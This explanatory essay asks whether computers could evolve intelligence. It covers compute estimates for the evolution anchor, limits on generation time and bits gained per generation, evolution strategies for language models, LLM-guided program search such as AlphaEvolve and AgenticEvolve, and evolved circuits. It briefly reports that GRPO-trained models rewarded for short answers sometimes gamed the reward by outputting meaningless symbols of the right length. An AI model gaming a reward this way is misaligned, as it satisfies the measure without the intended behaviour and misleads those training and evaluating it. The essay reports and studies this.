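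Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, tried to check Cotra's figure without counting animals. They took the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun, converted it into computation at the human body's efficiency, and got about 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Their agreement with Cotra is only limited support, because Ege Erdil, whose method they adapted, started from the same energy but got 10⁴⁵ FLOP with different assumptions about efficiency.

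Cotra treated the evolution anchor as a cautious case. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she gave it a weight of only 10 percent in her forecast, which put the median date for transformative AI at about 2050. That date now looks some twenty years too late, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, mainly because Cotra expected training methods to become roughly 30 percent more efficient each year, and they have become about three times as efficient each year. This error is a good reason to distrust the date, but it doesn't affect the estimate of how much computation went on in the brains of worms and insects. The gains also came in training neural networks, so they would not necessarily reduce the computation needed for an evolutionary search.

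### The computers of 2026

The largest training run known to Epoch AI by mid-2026 was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Cotra's estimate for evolution is 200 trillion times as large.

A fairer comparison might be with all the AI chips in the world. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that their total computing capacity equalled that of 15 million Nvidia H100 chips. Capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which suggests about 40 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists one H100 at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations per second, so 40 million could together reach about 8 × 10²² FLOPS. Real programs rarely keep a chip fully busy, but even at their full specified speed, these chips would need about forty billion years to perform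 10⁴¹ operations.

No single project has all of them. The record for one data center was 300,000 H100 equivalents in June 2025, and Epoch AI finds that it has doubled every seven months. If that pace held, the record in late 2026 would be about 1.6 million, or 3 × 10²¹ FLOPS. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee was then the world's largest AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would reach 10³⁴ FLOPS in about 27 years. But adding more of the same chips could not achieve this. The 15 million H100 equivalents of January 2026 drew over 10 gigawatts. At that efficiency, a machine with 10³⁴ FLOPS would need about 27,000 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun, based on Ahuja and Schmidt's solar figure. Most of the improvement would have to come from far more efficient chips or a search that needs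 far less computation.

### What an engineer could leave out

An engineer can skip metabolism as well as cells and sex, because computers run on electricity. Skipping metabolism doesn't lower either estimate further, because both already count only what neurons did. Evolving the molecules of the cell may have taken a large share of all the selection in the Earth's history, and bacteria and similar cells outnumber insects by hundreds of billions to one.

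An engineer could also reduce the neuron count itself by scoring candidates on intelligence alone. In nature, an animal with a slightly better brain may die of an infection, and the improvement dies with it. Immune systems and parasites keep evolving against each other, and much of natural selection goes into contests of this kind. Where life is short and dangerous, better learning has little time to help. Larger brains also use more energy and often take longer to mature, so selection can work against them even when they produce cleverer behaviour.

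Shulman and Bostrom list further inefficiencies in natural evolution. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and evolution doesn't exploit the tendency of some mutations to have similar effects. A population can also get stuck on a local fitness peak, where an engineer might notice the problem and set a smoother series of increasingly difficult tests. Simulating an animal's whole life includes every hour it spends resting, while a short, well-chosen test might measure its abilities with far fewer operations.

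Nobody knows how much computation all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom write that "the efficiency savings could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude", where an order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If we start from the corrected low estimate of 10³⁴ FLOPS, a saving of five orders of magnitude would still leave a search that needs about a million times the world's AI chips of 2026. A saving of ten would leave one that needs about thirteen times those chips. A saving of twenty-five would reduce the requirement to 10⁹ FLOPS, which an old phone can provide. People have run evolutionary searches on much faster machines for decades without getting near human level, so their methods clearly didn't combine the neurons that take the least computation to simulate with the largest saving. With the high estimate of 10⁴⁴ FLOPS, a saving of twenty-five orders of magnitude would let one large data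 center run the search, while a saving of ten would leave it far beyond present hardware.

The thousandfold error in the printed range is minor compared with this uncertainty. The premise that computers can repeat evolution on a human timescale depends almost entirely on a number that nobody knows how to estimate, as Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge. They rely instead on the more general argument that engineers will find some way to build intelligence.

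Starting from a later point in evolution would take less computation. Suppose someone already had a simulated ape and wanted to repeat only the last seven million years, roughly the time since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. With a population of ten million and 10¹⁵ FLOPS per brain, which is Cotra's figure for a human, the total is about 2 × 10³⁶ FLOP, some fifty thousand times less than the full evolution anchor. The world's AI chips of 2026 would still need nearly a million years, and someone would first have to create the simulated ape.

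### Bodies and a world to live in

The neuron counts also leave out the computation that a computer search might need to simulate the animals' surroundings, since natural evolution took place in a physical world that already existed. Sempere compares this with AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, whose training required a simulated board as well as a simulated player. Creatures that sense and act would also need simulated bodies.

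Sempere didn't know how rich the simulated world would have to be. His examples were the computer game Minecraft, which runs on about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOPS, and the atmospheric simulations that weather forecasters run on supercomputers. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated how much computation it would take to run such simulations for the whole history of nervous systems. They got 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Minecraft and 4 × 10²⁹ for the atmosphere, both negligible compared with a total of 10⁴¹.

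But these estimates cover only one world, which all of Cotra's 10²¹ worms would have to share. If each worm needed its own Minecraft world, simulating the worlds would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, fifty million times as much as simulating the nervous systems. So the environment could take a negligible share of the computation or nearly all of it, depending on how many creatures can share a simulation and how much detail each of them needs.

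The most demanding proposal, from a blogger called Meandering Moose in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, is to simulate living things and their surroundings molecule by molecule. Ahuja and Schmidt estimate that this would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP at one operation per atom per second, and they think one operation is far too few.

Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best place to evolve intelligence is a close copy of nature. An artificial environment could reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving, whereas nature often rewarded fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. Many AI programs already develop in very simple settings, such as games or systems for proving theorems. This is plausible, but when Ahuja and Schmidt tried to work out the simplest adequate world, they found that the estimate then depends on a guess about what evolution could have done without, rather than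 on what it actually used.

### How long would the generations take?

At 25 years per generation, seven million years is 280,000 generations. If each generation takes one minute to test, testing them all in sequence takes about 194 days. At an hour each it takes 32 years, at a day each about 770 years, and at a month each about 23,000 years.

Adding parallel computers stops shortening these times once there are enough to test a whole generation at once. A thousand machines can test a thousand candidates at the same time, so a generation takes about as long as one test. A second thousand machines would sit idle, because the computer can't breed the next candidates until it has scored the current ones and selected the best as parents.

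They could test a larger population, which sometimes reduces the number of generations, as it did in the toy problem. But the formula fitted to the 50-digit version never falls below about eleven generations, however many mutants there are. Our ancestors lived in populations of thousands or more, so the figure of 280,000 generations already includes much of this benefit. Separate runs help even less. Ahuja and Schmidt quote John Schulman's remark that doing many independent computations and keeping one result is much less useful than a single computation that runs many times longer.

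It therefore matters how short a test can be. Suppose a candidate had to grow up and learn for 25 simulated years, as people do, and the test had to be over in a minute. The simulation would have to run about 13 million times faster than life. If simulating a brain in real time takes 10¹⁵ FLOPS, all the world's AI chips in 2026 would have enough computing power for only about six candidates at once. Even then, the chips could not exchange signals fast enough. Each thousandth of a second of brain activity would have to be simulated in less than a tenth of a billionth of a second, and light travels only about two centimetres in that time.

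A test lasting a month is much more feasible. The simulation would run 300 times faster than real time, and in theory the largest data center of 2026 could run about ten thousand candidates at once. That is a reasonable population, but 280,000 generations would take 23,000 years.

The same problem arises if the candidates are modern neural networks that need training before anyone can score them. As of 2025, the largest data center could do more than 20 training runs a month at the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023 (Lee, *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, 2025). A search on that scale would have a population of about twenty and a generation time of a month. The biggest models take longer to train, and Epoch AI reports economic reasons to keep a training run under about nine months. At nine months per generation, the sequence would take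 210,000 years.

Evolving robots would be even slower. Someone might give the candidates real bodies to avoid simulating a world, but those bodies couldn't move or fall faster than physics allows. Shulman and Bostrom think it might then take millions of years to repeat the important developments. If robots needed 25 years to grow up, it would take as long as it took our ancestors.

These times cover only the evolution from apes to people. The first neurons appeared perhaps 600 million years ago. If generations lasted a year on average, repeating evolution from that point would take more than a thousand years, even if each generation took only a minute to test.

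An engineer might need far fewer generations than nature did, because natural evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Breeding only from the most intelligent candidates in each generation and choosing more cleverly which variations to try should both speed up the process. But if testing each generation took a month, a ten-year project would have room for only 120 generations, and each would have to achieve as much as about 2,300 generations did in nature.

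## Why guided search needs fewer trials than blind mutation

Whether a ten-year search could do the work of 280,000 generations in 120 depends on how much information each generation supplies and how much of it the search can use.

### Bits per generation

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay published a simple model of how fast selection accumulates information. It uses the counting problem again, but with strings of G digits and a larger population. In each generation the population doubles by breeding, and then the less fit half dies. If mutation is the only source of variation, the population gains up to about one correct digit, or one bit, per generation. If parents also mix their digits, as animals do through sex, the gain can be on the order of √G bits per generation.

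The square root comes from the spread of the scores. Random strings of 100 digits have 50 ones on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the better half of them average about 54. If the survivors only copied themselves, the spread would shrink each round until nearly all the strings were identical, and further progress would depend on new mutations. Sex keeps the spread wide because a child can inherit good digits from each parent that the other lacks. The next generation can therefore gain about four more ones.

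For longer strings, the gain in the first generation is about 0.4√G correct digits, where G is the length of the string. With 100 million digits, roughly the information content of the human genome, that is 4,000 digits. A population of random strings would become nearly perfect in about 20,000 generations, whereas gaining one digit per generation would take about 50 million generations.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a much lower limit, which he first derived in 1995 and which applies to both sexual and asexual reproduction. He counts information in bodies and behaviour instead of in genes. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and after many generations all have blue, the species has gained one bit. When each pair has N offspring, the long-run gain is less than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and two bits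 for eight. This total also covers the immune system and every other trait, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than one bit per generation.

Worden considers MacKay's model irrelevant to real species because it lets every digit contribute independently. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. That alone does little to weaken MacKay's result, because his model uses only the ranking of the creatures, and a product of positive factors ranks them the same way as the sum of the factors' logarithms. The objection is much stronger where one wrong part reduces the whole product to zero, because the fitness landscape then has gaps that no single change can cross. Worden grants that his own proof is not rigorous and that both results depend on the choice of model.

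If his limit is right, the step from ape to human could have added at most 280,000 bits, or just 35 kilobytes, to the brain's design over 280,000 generations. To match that in 120 generations, the ten-year search would need about 2,300 bits from each. Stricter breeding could not supply them, because doubling the number of offspring adds only one bit per generation, and even 2,000 offspring per pair would give only about ten.

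But an engineer can use a score for more than deciding which candidates survive. On a test with 800 questions, a score can take 801 values, so it carries at most 9.6 bits, and about 240 candidates could in principle supply the 2,300 bits. Real scores carry much less, since most fall close together and the differences are partly chance. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the information, but it shows how much a search discards if it keeps the best candidate and ignores the other scores.

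### One score or billions of slopes

Gradient training gets far more information from each trial than blind mutation does. A language model is a neural network that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called weights. When the model makes a prediction, a procedure called backpropagation works backward through the calculation and finds how much a small change to each weight would raise or lower the error. For a model with seven billion weights, this produces seven billion slopes, together called the gradient, whereas testing one mutated copy of the model produces a single score. Computing the gradient takes only about three times as much arithmetic as running the model once.

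Researchers can estimate the gradient from scores alone by changing the weights at random many times and seeing which changes go with higher scores. But the estimate gets noisier as the number of weights grows. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) gives its sampling variance for a table of weights with m rows and n columns as proportional to mn + 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, which is a small part of a large model, that factor is about 17 million.

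Backpropagation only works when the error varies smoothly with the weights. Predicting text provides such an error, because the model gives a probability to every possible next word and training can raise the probability of the right one. Checking whether a finished program runs or a sum is correct doesn't provide one. Reinforcement learning works around this by having the model produce several answers, scoring them, and using backpropagation to make the better answers more probable, while evolutionary search can use the scores directly.

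### Evolution strategies

The version of evolutionary search that now works on large language models is called an evolution strategy. The original version, from the 1960s, compared one parent with one child and kept the better, as in the search for a hundred ones. The modern version has five steps:

1. Start with one parent model.
2. Make N copies, and add a small random number to every weight of every copy.
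3. Give all the copies the same test and record their scores.
4. Convert each score into the number of standard deviations by which it is above or below the average for that generation.
5. Multiply each copy's random changes by its converted score, average the results, and add a small multiple of that average to the parent.

In symbols, if εᵢ stands for the random changes made to copy i and Zᵢ for its converted score, then

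new weights = old weights + (α/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + Z₂ε₂ + … + Z_Nε_N),

where α sets the size of the step. Suppose three copies score 70, 60 and 50. Their converted scores are 1.22, 0 and −1.22, so the parent moves toward the first copy's changes and away from the third's. A bad candidate is as useful as a good one. None of the three survives, and the next parent is a model that nobody has yet tested.

Researchers had used this method on networks with up to a few million weights, usually with populations of a thousand or more, and generally assumed it would not work with billions. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied it to all the weights of models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using a population of just 30. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6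 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared the results with PPO and GRPO, the two most common reinforcement learning methods for language models.

| Model (billions of weights) | Accuracy before training | Best reinforcement learning result | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (0.5) | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7) | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
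| Llama 3.1 (8) | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Across the seven models Qiu and colleagues tried, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO, both reinforcement learning methods. It usually matched the final performance of reinforcement learning with less than a fifth as many answers to training questions. It also used less memory because it needs no backpropagation. They tuned reinforcement learning separately for each model but used the same settings for every evolution run, which put evolution at a disadvantage.

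Countdown is a narrow test, however. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for short answers. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced meaningless symbols of the right length unless they were penalized for drifting too far from the original model. Those trained with the evolution strategy did not do this in any of its runs. The researchers hypothesize that evolution is less likely to exploit the reward in this way because it needs many similar models to score well.

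### How thirty candidates can steer seven billion weights

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-weight Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles, scoring 30 mutated copies in each generation. The parent model kept improving, even though so few scores ought to give an almost worthless estimate of the gradient. Some copies beat their parent at first, but it continued to improve even after all 30 copies in each generation were worse than it.

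In Dailey and colleagues' explanation, almost any random change to the weights partway through training makes the model worse, and a larger change makes it worse still. With seven billion weights, random changes made at the same scale differ in size by only about one part in 100,000, so their size lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Measuring each score relative to the average removes this shared drop, and the remaining differences still indicate which directions are better. Dailey and colleagues checked this by testing the same 300 random directions at several sizes. The directions that did best when the changes were small also tended to do best when they were large, even where every large change made the model worse.

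Averaging does the rest. In a simplified landscape that slopes evenly, each update moves the model an expected distance α along the gradient and a distance of about

α × √(d/N)

in irrelevant directions, where d is the number of weights. With one candidate and seven billion weights, the irrelevant movement is about 84,000 times the useful movement. With 30 candidates it is about 15,000 times. Making the two equal would take about seven billion candidates. Dailey and colleagues found that 30 are enough because the model tolerates an enormous amount of irrelevant movement, so once averaging has reduced the harm from it, a larger population hardly improves the step.

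Keeping only the best of the 30 directions, scaled down to the size of a normal update, also improved the model, but less than averaging all 30 did. Making the random changes small enough for some copies to beat their parent slowed training, because the differences between copies were then mostly noise.

A search with thirty candidates per generation can still take a lot of computation. These runs lasted 500 generations and tested every candidate on all 800 training problems, which comes to 15,000 model tests and 12 million answers. Dailey and colleagues used the full set of problems to make the effect clear, so other runs may need fewer problems.

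The starting point matters as much as the method. According to *Neural Thickets* (2026), ordinary training on large amounts of text leaves a model's weights close to many other settings that do better on particular tasks. On some tasks, most random changes improve accuracy. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 candidates on school mathematics problems, using models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion weights. The larger the model, the closer the small populations came to the results of the largest population. If the number of weights were the main obstacle, larger models should have needed more candidates.

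In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025), Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues trained a small language model from random weights without gradients, using populations of up to 1,048,576 candidates. To make this practical, they built the random changes to each table of weights by multiplying two thin tables. A 4,096 by 4,096 table then needs as few as 8,192 random numbers instead of 17 million, and all the candidates can share most of the computation. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-weight models with large populations.

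Their small model predicted unseen text with an error of 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a model that they trained with backpropagation. This shows that evolution can train at least a small language model from random weights, but the two models had different designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method. They found that training from random weights required large populations, whereas a few dozen candidates are enough to adjust a model that has already learned from text.

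### When a language model writes the mutations

Evolutionary search can also work on programs instead of weights. Classical genetic programming swaps or alters pieces of code without any information about what the code does, and most such changes break the program. A language model can propose changes that a programmer might make, so more of the trials test programs with a reasonable chance of working.

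Google DeepMind's FunSearch, from 2023, was the first widely known system of this kind. It kept a database of programs divided into groups called islands, put some high-scoring programs into a prompt, and asked a language model to write another. A separate program ran and scored the result. FunSearch found new constructions in combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements, and a new rule for packing items into bins as they arrive. The standard rule, Best Fit, puts each item into the fullest bin that still has room for it. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured both rules on a standard set of test problems and found that Best Fit used 5.8 percent more bins than a theoretical minimum, while FunSearch's rule used 5.3 percent more.

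AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, extended the method to much larger programs. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the fitness test. The system picks a parent program and some other good ones from its database, shows them to Gemini language models with their scores, and asks for edits. It runs the edited program, scores it, and adds it to the database, where it can become a parent in a later round.

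AlphaEvolve's best-known result was a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method, from 1969, needed 49. Google DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems and reported that it matched the best known solution on about three quarters of them and improved on it in about a fifth. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made a piece of software used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which shortened the training by about 1 percent.

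All of these tasks have a fitness test that a computer can run and that gives partial credit. A faster program or an algorithm with fewer multiplications is measurably better, even when it is far from the best possible.

### Letting the model run its own experiments

In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the language model normally writes each candidate in a single request and can't run any code before submitting it. The system that Peng and colleagues published in October 2026, also called AgenticEvolve, removes this restriction. A language model runs each island in one long conversation, and between submissions it can write and run up to ten experiments. Peng and colleagues compared this system with an otherwise identical version that couldn't run experiments, so any difference in results should come from the experiments.

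In one task, bin packing, the problems used for scoring were hidden, but the model had information about how they were generated and could create similar ones. With the DeepSeek model, the final programs averaged 3.42 percent above the theoretical minimum with experiments and 5.54 percent without them. With two other language models, the averages were 3.70 versus 5.98 percent and 4.46 versus 6.30 percent. Each average covers five runs. The advantage also held on new problems. On a second task, scheduling jobs in a simulated workshop, experiments reduced delays with all three models, though the difference was not statistically significant for one of them.

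In one run, the improvement came from work the model did before submitting anything. It generated 400 packing problems and measured how Best Fit wasted space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for even the smallest item, accounted for 58 percent of the waste. The model then estimated how much space a bin would eventually waste, given the room it had left. It turned these estimates into a new packing rule and adjusted the rule on the problems it had generated. Its first submission reduced the excess from 6.55 to 5.39 percent.

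In the second part of the study, Peng and colleagues compared how well AgenticEvolve and three existing systems could find the equations behind twelve sets of scientific data. In LLM-SR, a language model proposes equations but can't run experiments. SR-Scientist is a single language model agent that can analyse the data, and PySR uses genetic programming without a language model. The researchers counted an equation as recovered if it had the correct structure, allowing for extra terms too small to matter.

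| System | Equations recovered, out of 12 | Formal evaluations | Language model cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | 11 | 316 | $6.54 |
| AgenticEvolve without experiments | 6 | 3,988 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | 6 | 83 | $6.59 |
| LLM-SR | 3 | 12,000 | $111.34 |
| PySR | 1 | not counted | none |

Letting the model run experiments nearly doubled the number of equations it recovered, at about half the cost. In one problem, a population grew at a rate that rose and fell periodically, and the standard fitting routine kept settling on the wrong frequency. Without experiments, the model had to guess frequencies and submit them one at a time. It first submitted an equation of the right form with a guessed frequency on its 54th attempt, and found an accurate enough frequency on its 107th. With experiments, it scanned the possible frequencies itself, and two of the three islands submitted the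 exact equation on their first attempt.

Counting only formal evaluations overstates the saving, because each experiment can include many informal trials, such as the scan of frequencies. The cost in dollars, which includes the language model's work on the experiments, did not always fall. In bin packing, the experiments made a run about 2.5 to 11 times as expensive, although the most expensive runs still cost only about $4.50 on average. Peng and colleagues ran each system only once on each equation, so the exact counts could change if they repeated the study.

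Even so, the comparison supports Turing's view that tracing the cause of a weakness speeds up the search, although here a language model does part of the experimenter's job.

### What evolution does now

Gradient training on human data, not evolution, produced the leading language models of 2026. Developers first train a model to predict enormous amounts of human-made text and other material, then adjust it with further examples and reinforcement learning. Both stages normally use backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues present an alternative to backpropagation but still describe it as the typical way to train language models, and Qiu and colleagues call reinforcement learning the predominant method for the later adjustment.

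Evolution has a supporting role, mostly where a result is easy to score but hard to reach by following a gradient. Researchers use it to find algorithms, to speed up software, including some of the software that trains AI models, and to adjust finished models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), for example, used an evolution strategy to train a model to judge correctly whether it knew an answer. The score depended on comparing the model's answer with its separate statement about whether it knew the answer, which is awkward for backpropagation but simple for an evolution strategy. Researchers also apply evolution to agents that rewrite their own code and to the judges that score the candidates.

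Guided search can also produce training data. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to combine pieces of different attempts at a problem, much as sex combines genes from two parents. The system also divides each problem into smaller goals, so that an unfinished attempt can earn partial credit. The model is then trained on the successful solutions. On difficult multi-step reasoning questions, ordinary GRPO training lowered one small model's accuracy from 4.0 to 2.1 percent because it found too few good examples. Training on solutions from the evolutionary search brought consistent gains.

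Xu and colleagues give one reason recombination might help. Under certain assumptions, the answers a language model writes from start to finish almost always fall within a narrow band of probability, and the chance of an answer outside it shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. Splicing two answers together can produce one outside the band, which somewhat weakens the objection that a search guided by a language model can only find things close to what people have already written. Most answers outside the band may still be wrong, so the search depends on a test that can pick out the good ones.

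### Is this evidence for evolution from scratch?

The success of these systems is weak evidence that blind evolution could produce intelligence. The language model that proposes changes to a program has already learned from millions of programs people wrote. When it looks for an equation to describe a growing population, it can start from forms that scientists have used for generations. PySR, which had no such help, recovered one of the twelve equations, compared with AgenticEvolve's eleven. PySR's result depends partly on its settings and on the choice of problems, but it is closer to what a blind search would achieve.

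The evolution strategies of Qiu and colleagues use random mutations, but they depend on human knowledge in a different way, because they start from a model that gradient training has already brought close to many good solutions. Their population of 30 is therefore not an estimate of what a search would need if it started from random weights or a simulated worm.

Sarkar and colleagues' small model did begin with random weights, so it is the best evidence here for evolution as a replacement for gradients. But its fitness test was how well it predicted human-written text. Almost every character of that text gives such a model something to learn from, and the text already contains the results of human thought. Natural selection produced the first thinking animals without any comparable guidance.

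A defender of the evolutionary argument could reasonably suggest that engineers start with the best models of 2026, use them to generate variations, and keep selecting. This would avoid most of the work of repeating natural history. But the evolution of human beings is little evidence that the plan would succeed, because natural selection never got its variations from a system that had learned from human work. The case for the plan depends instead on how far language models can go beyond what they learned from people, and on whether anyone can write a fitness test that keeps rewarding real improvements.

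## What "without being understood" means

An engineer who evolves a mind without understanding it could be ignorant in three ways. She could start with no theory of intelligence. She could end up with a working machine that nobody can explain. Or she could, like everyone else, be unable to predict what the machine will do in conditions it wasn't tested in. The evolutionary argument requires only that the lack of a theory is no obstacle, but people's examples are mostly of things nobody could explain or predict.

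Small experiments show that these kinds of ignorance don't always go together. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories from people who evolve programs and robots. In one, Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that passes on one selected input signal. One solution seemed to have too few rules to do the job, so the experimenters suspected a bug. They tested it on every possible input, and it was right every time. They could then predict everything it would do, and they knew what a multiplexer was, but they couldn't explain how this one worked. When they studied the code, they found that the order in which the system evaluated the rules did part of the computation.

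In another story, digital organisms evolved to follow a trail of nutrients. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best of them to take one step too many. One organism stopped exactly at the end because it counted its steps, a method that nobody had thought of beforehand but that was easy to explain afterwards. The explanation, unlike the perfect score, lets us predict that the organism would stop too early on a longer trail.

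But knowing how a program works doesn't always make it predictable. Lehman and colleagues point to a well-known result in computer science that, for many programs, nobody can tell the outcome without running them.

### Building what nobody can explain

The computer scientist Danny Hillis designed the Connection Machine, a computer with many processors working in parallel, because he wanted to build a machine that could think. At first he believed that engineers could build each piece of intelligence separately. By 1995, in *Close to the Singularity*, he had concluded that this would take three hundred years. Engineers manage complicated projects by dividing them into parts, such as vision and grammar, and agreeing on how the parts will connect, but Hillis doubted that the brain divides so neatly.

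He thought evolution might do better, because it had already produced programs he could not have written. To evolve a program that sorts words alphabetically, he started with about a hundred million random sequences of instructions. He kept the 10 percent that came closest to sorting, bred them by exchanging pieces of their code, and added mutations. Each generation took a few milliseconds. The final program sorted perfectly and more efficiently than any he could write by hand, but he could not say how it worked.

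In a 2016 interview, Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer*, he said he could see every line of code but couldn't explain why those instructions sorted numbers. He compared this to the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists know each of its few hundred nerve cells and how they connect, yet they can't really explain how the worm works.

Hillis's program is a good example of a product that its maker can't explain. It is a weaker example of building without a theory, because he understood sorting well and could check the results. Hugo de Garis, who led an artificial brain project at the Japanese research institute ATR, made a more general claim in a 1996 paper, *"CAM-Brain" ATR's Billion Neuron Artificial Brain Project*. He argued that "what is too complex to be humanly designable, might still be buildable", because evolutionary algorithms have what he called "complexity independence".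 The search uses only a score, so the internal complexity of the candidates doesn't matter as long as the score keeps rising. He conceded that the products would tend to be black boxes, which made the method better engineering than science.

The argument is sound if the score keeps rising, but on a needle landscape the score never starts to rise. His own project also needed a lot of design. He planned to evolve thousands of small neural networks and connect them into a brain of a billion neurons by 2001. Evolution produced a sequence of growth signals, which made trails of cells extend, turn or split until they formed a network. People had to write the rules for how the cells responded to those signals, over 11,000 of them for a two-dimensional version and an expected 150,000 for a three-dimensional one.

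*ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, a later account by de Garis, Korkin and Shimohara, describes hardware for up to 32,000 evolved modules of about a thousand neurons each. People were to specify what each module did and how the modules fitted together. In a mailing-list post from about the same time, de Garis wrote, "I have no idea how my evolved circuits do their thing", but he also expected to need several dozen engineers to specify the modules and several "brain architects" for the overall design. So although evolution would produce the modules, people would still have to decide which ones a mind needs, and a theory of intelligence would have been most useful for that decision.

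Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous. *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, points out that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and that people can use gradient training without understanding intelligence either. This is convincing evidence that builders don't need a theory of intelligence, but it doesn't show how much they must know about other things, such as what to reward.

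Hillis also considered whether anyone should trust a program that nobody can explain, for example to fly a plane. He answered that passengers already trust human pilots, whose brains came from a very similar process, and that he had less confidence in the plane, which engineers had designed. But people trust pilots partly because pilots have flown safely in many conditions. A newly evolved program has only its test results, and experiments with electronic circuits show how closely an evolved design can fit the conditions it was tested in.

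### A chip that could tell two tones apart

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) evolved a circuit to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. He used a chip that a computer can rewire by loading bits into the chip's memory. The circuit used only a 10-by-10 corner of the chip's cells, and 1,800 bits determined what those hundred cells did and how they connected. An engineer would normally give such a circuit a clock or another timing component. Thompson's circuit had none, and each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times too fast to time the tones on its own. Many people thought the task was impossible.

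The computer loaded each candidate onto the real chip and played it ten half-second tones, five of each kind, in random order. A candidate scored higher the more its average output voltage differed between the two tones. Each generation had 50 candidates. The best survived unchanged, and offspring with an average of 2.7 mutations each filled the other 49 places. At five seconds per test, 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

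The best of the original random circuits put out 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best circuit was mostly copying its input to its output. By generation 3,500, its output looked perfect, at 0 volts for the low tone and 5 volts for the high one. The last stray spikes had gone by about generation 4,100.

Thompson then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. He traced every connection that could reach the output, which eliminated about half the cells. Next, a program fixed the output of one cell after another at a constant value and released it if the circuit got worse. Only 32 cells affected how well the circuit worked. Some of these had no wired path by which they could affect the output, but the circuit still worked less well when he fixed their values, and with one of them it failed badly. He suggested that they might influence their neighbours through the power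 supply or by electromagnetic coupling.

The chip's designers meant its cells to act as logic gates, which are either on or off. But each gate is made of transistors with a continuous range of behaviour, and the fitness test did not discourage circuits from using that range. Later analysis traced the circuit's ability to measure time to some subtle electrical property that changed its internal delays according to the input frequency. The property may have been stray capacitance, but this was not confirmed.

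Thompson could still learn a good deal about how the circuit would behave. For tones not used during evolution, it gave a steady 5 volts above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts below about 1.6 kHz. It worked across the ten-degree temperature range in which it had evolved, but it made errors at 43°C, when he put a light bulb next to the chip, and at 23.5°C, when he opened the laboratory windows. When he loaded it onto a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and a hundred more generations of evolution restored perfect performance.

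These tests let him plan a better experiment even though he could not fully explain the circuit. He proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that a circuit relying on the quirks of one chip would score badly. He acknowledged that this might not work, since no test could cover every combination of conditions.

Thompson's circuit was both efficient and hard to understand because the search could use interactions that a human designer would have had to rule out. Designers divide a circuit into parts and limit how the parts affect one another, because otherwise they couldn't work out what it would do. To design this circuit on paper, someone would have needed equations for the interactions of every piece of metal and silicon in it, whereas the search needed only the measured voltages.

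### The oscillator that was a radio

Paul Layzell ran a similar experiment with ten transistors, which a computer could connect in any arrangement through programmable switches. He wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a signal repeating 25,000 times a second. Oscillators normally use a capacitor for timing, but he gave the search none. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), report that 10 of his 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency.

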